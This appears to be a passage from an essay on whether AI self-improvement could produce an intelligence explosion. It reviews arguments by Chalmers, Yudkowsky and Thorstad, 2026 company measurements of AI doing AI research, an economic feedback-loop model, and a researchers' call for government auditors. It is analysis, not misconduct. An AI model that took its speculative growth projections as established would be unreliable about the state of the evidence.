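As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers observed that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would design nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because the thesis is about designing intelligence and Turing's computers were far less intelligent than he was. A comparison between two people also tells us little about machines far more intelligent than either. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he added that a limited gain in intelligence combined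 with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

Chalmers also noticed that the thesis may be true on one measure of intelligence and false on another. If we replace the scores in the first column with their logarithms, each machine adds the same small amount, and the explosion becomes a straight line. He therefore had to restrict the thesis to measures that agree with our intuitions.

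He solved this by restating the argument without referring to intelligence. The new version needs an ability, G, that makes machines at least proportionately better at building machines with G as they gain more of it. It also needs an ability, H, that we care about and that rises with G. His example of G is programming, which makes Good's 1951 remark about a machine that does its own programming seem well chosen. But H might not rise much with G. Machines could become extremely good programmers without becoming much better at science, war or making peace.

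The table also leaves out time. Ord found that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes two years, steady gains of 10% bring the level past 200 after sixteen years, but growth is still only exponential. Chalmers got a true singularity only by also assuming that each generation is twice as fast as the last, as in Solomonoff's model.

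Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a choice by people or machines not to build the next system. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would probably not stop the research, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

### The replies to Chalmers

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak on the subject in New York. In a post on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, he complained that Chalmers read too much science fiction. Even if that were true, it would not make any of Chalmers's premises false.

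The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, invited others to comment on it. The logician Selmer Bringsjord used the same mathematics as Polanyi and Lucas. Theorists rank machines by the kinds of problem they can solve in principle, and Bringsjord argued that a machine of one rank cannot create a machine of a higher one. But a superintelligence need not have a higher rank than the machine that creates it, because ability can differ greatly within a rank, as it may between a brilliant mathematician and a poor one.

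Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. He argued that if all the minds in a society sped up together, life would seem normal to them, while outsiders would see only activity too fast to follow. Several other commentators wrote about consciousness and uploading.

In 2012 Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he thanked the contributors for their 26 pieces. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he had already named as perhaps the most promising target. Most of the philosophers and scientists discussed other things instead, including the familiar questions about minds.

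### Yudkowsky on returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky did examine the question of returns in a 2013 report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which too began with Good's argument. He thought the key issue was "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes when it uses its ability to get faster hardware, more hardware or better methods of thinking.

Yudkowsky's most interesting evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years. Natural selection does not improve its own methods, yet it kept producing better brains, and the later improvements do not seem to have taken far longer than the earlier ones. He inferred that the returns on improving a mind do not fall sharply near the human level, so a mind that used each gain to look for the next should do better than natural selection did.

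The inference has two weak points. Selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time, for instance because clever rivals made cleverness more valuable, and this would hide diminishing returns. The evolution from ape to human also does not show what happens beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky treated the question as open and proposed that each side write down its growth curves and say which ones history had already refuted.

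### Thorstad's case against the explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad divided the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, which is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents; a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate; and a claim that the growth will cause a break in human history. He mainly disputed the second part, arguing that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had given nearly enough evidence for it.

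Thorstad's reasons include bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. He could draw on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

An eighteenfold increase in research effort could still allow an explosion, because engineers doubled the number of transistors about twenty times in that period. If the effort grew evenly, each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. Suppose that machines do the research, and that doubling their speed doubles the work they do in a year. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes about fourteen months and the one after that about eight. Each improvement is harder than the last, but the machines' speed grows faster than the work required.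 Progress would slow only if each doubling needed more than twice as much research as the one before.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also argues, in general terms, that progress can accelerate even while further improvements require more work. Bloom's finding therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it doesn't support the hypothesis either, because twice as many transistors will not produce twice as much research if the machines have to wait for experiments or a new chip factory. Bloom and his colleagues found that, relative to progress, research productivity had fallen much faster in other industries.

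Thorstad also argued that performance has risen slowly compared with the resources used to improve it. In chess, for example, programmers have had to multiply a program's computing power repeatedly, adding a fairly steady number of rating points each time. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. This is Chalmers's problem of scale again, and it makes both sides' arguments harder to support. To judge whether steady rating gains are small, we have to know what the stronger player can do that the weaker one can't, and chess ratings don't measure whether it can design a better player.

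Thorstad showed that accelerating growth is a substantial assumption that its defenders have to support with evidence. When he wrote, there was little direct evidence about machines doing AI research, because they did very little of it.

### Counting the machines' work

By 2026 they were doing a great deal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that some observers saw this as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

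The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse took the first view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argued that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. They start from a machine that does a researcher's work, whether or not it has a mind. Like Good in 1970, they discuss machine minds among the consequences, where they consider how people should treat digital beings that might matter morally.

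In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which includes figures from inside the company. They define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and say this has not happened yet. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said the latest model quadrupled their output, an estimate that Anthropic also considers somewhat too high.

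Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the program run faster. In May 2025 its model sped the program up about 3 times on average, and in April 2026 a newer model sped it up about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to speed it up 4 times. This progress looks like the first column of the table or better, but the result depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

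METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a test that started from a program with much less room for improvement. Volunteers have made a similar training program 33 times faster through 82 separate improvements. METR gave six AI models a version from March 2026, which was already heavily optimised, and let them spend up to $10,000 on speeding it up further. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. We can't compare the two results directly because the models and tasks differ, but they fit the usual pattern of diminishing returns, in which the easy gains come first.

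Anthropic also tested the models' judgment. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which had been given the outcome of the work, judged whether each answer was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

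Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing which problems to work on matters most, and that people still do this. The objection descends from Lovelace's. They reply that most progress in AI comes from the kind of small steps that Claude can already carry out, and that research taste may be another ability that machines lack at first and later acquire, as they learnt to explain jokes. Turing had also refused to name a human ability that machines would never have. But Favaro and Clark mention neither Turing nor Good, and they rely on their own measurements, which they could have made without knowing about the philosophical debate.

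They are more worried about bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. If review takes a fifth of the total working time and doesn't get faster, the whole process can become at most five times as fast, even if everything else takes no time.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to put numbers on the whole loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The authors ask whether this loop can speed up progress without any growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest usable version, it happens when

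(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

Each factor is a ratio of proportional changes. For example, if 1% more research leads in the long run to 1% better algorithms, the return to research is 1. The condition is met only if an improvement leads, through the loop, to a larger one.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because both research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On this index, the third factor is about 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

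To estimate the actual figure, they took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points that separate two of the company's models, one from February 2025 and one from 2026:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

That is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three factors gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. The staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true average may be lower. But the current figure may be higher than the average, which covers more than a year, because Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising.

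The answer is also sensitive to the first factor. They mention a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would pass it. But they think research effort may now be growing much faster too, which would raise the threshold again. Only the companies have the data to settle this. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

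Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at messier work. Chalmers had described the same possibility with his abilities G and H.

These economists drew on Good. They quote his sentence that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and answer that it need not follow if ideas become harder to find or something blocks the loop of self-improvement. They trace the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky, who was extending Good's argument. But their equations come from growth economics, mainly a 1995 model by Charles Jones, and they do not cite Turing. They judge machines by results, as economists would without Turing's influence, counting research as automatable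 when AI can make improvements at least as good as a human researcher's at the same cost.

### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and others published a warning to governments. According to GovAI's summary of their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. The group wants governments to place auditors inside the leading AI companies and develop ways to slow an explosion.

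This seems to contradict Cunningham and colleagues, but part of the disagreement is about words. The economists define an intelligence explosion as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, while Hinton and the others mean that years of progress happen in months or less. If research became twenty times faster for six months and then slowed down again, ten years of progress would happen in half a year. Hinton and the others would call that an explosion, but the economists would call it a growth spurt.

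The paper's main figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported that in August its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

The authors argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced systems, because many copies of an AI system can run at once. But a million copies of one system would tend to make the same mistakes, and they would compete for the same computers to run their experiments. The authors recognise some of these limits. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they accept that hardware, diminishing returns and the difficulty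 of automating everything could prevent an explosion or stop one.

The rise from 1% to 26% shows how quickly machines are taking over the work, but not whether each generation is better at improving the next. Machines do all the work in both columns of the table, so their share of it does not distinguish one column from the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), which credits Good with the idea, points out that more participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement.

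*From Grind to Grasp*, also from October, proposes a better test. A system passes if it helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. If every machine in the table has the same resources, the machines whose gains halve fail immediately, because the first one adds only 5 points where its human makers added 10. A company could apply the test by giving each new model the same budget to improve the next one and recording the results. Anthropic's speed test is a small version of this, but in it Claude speeds up a program that trains a small model, not the next Claude.
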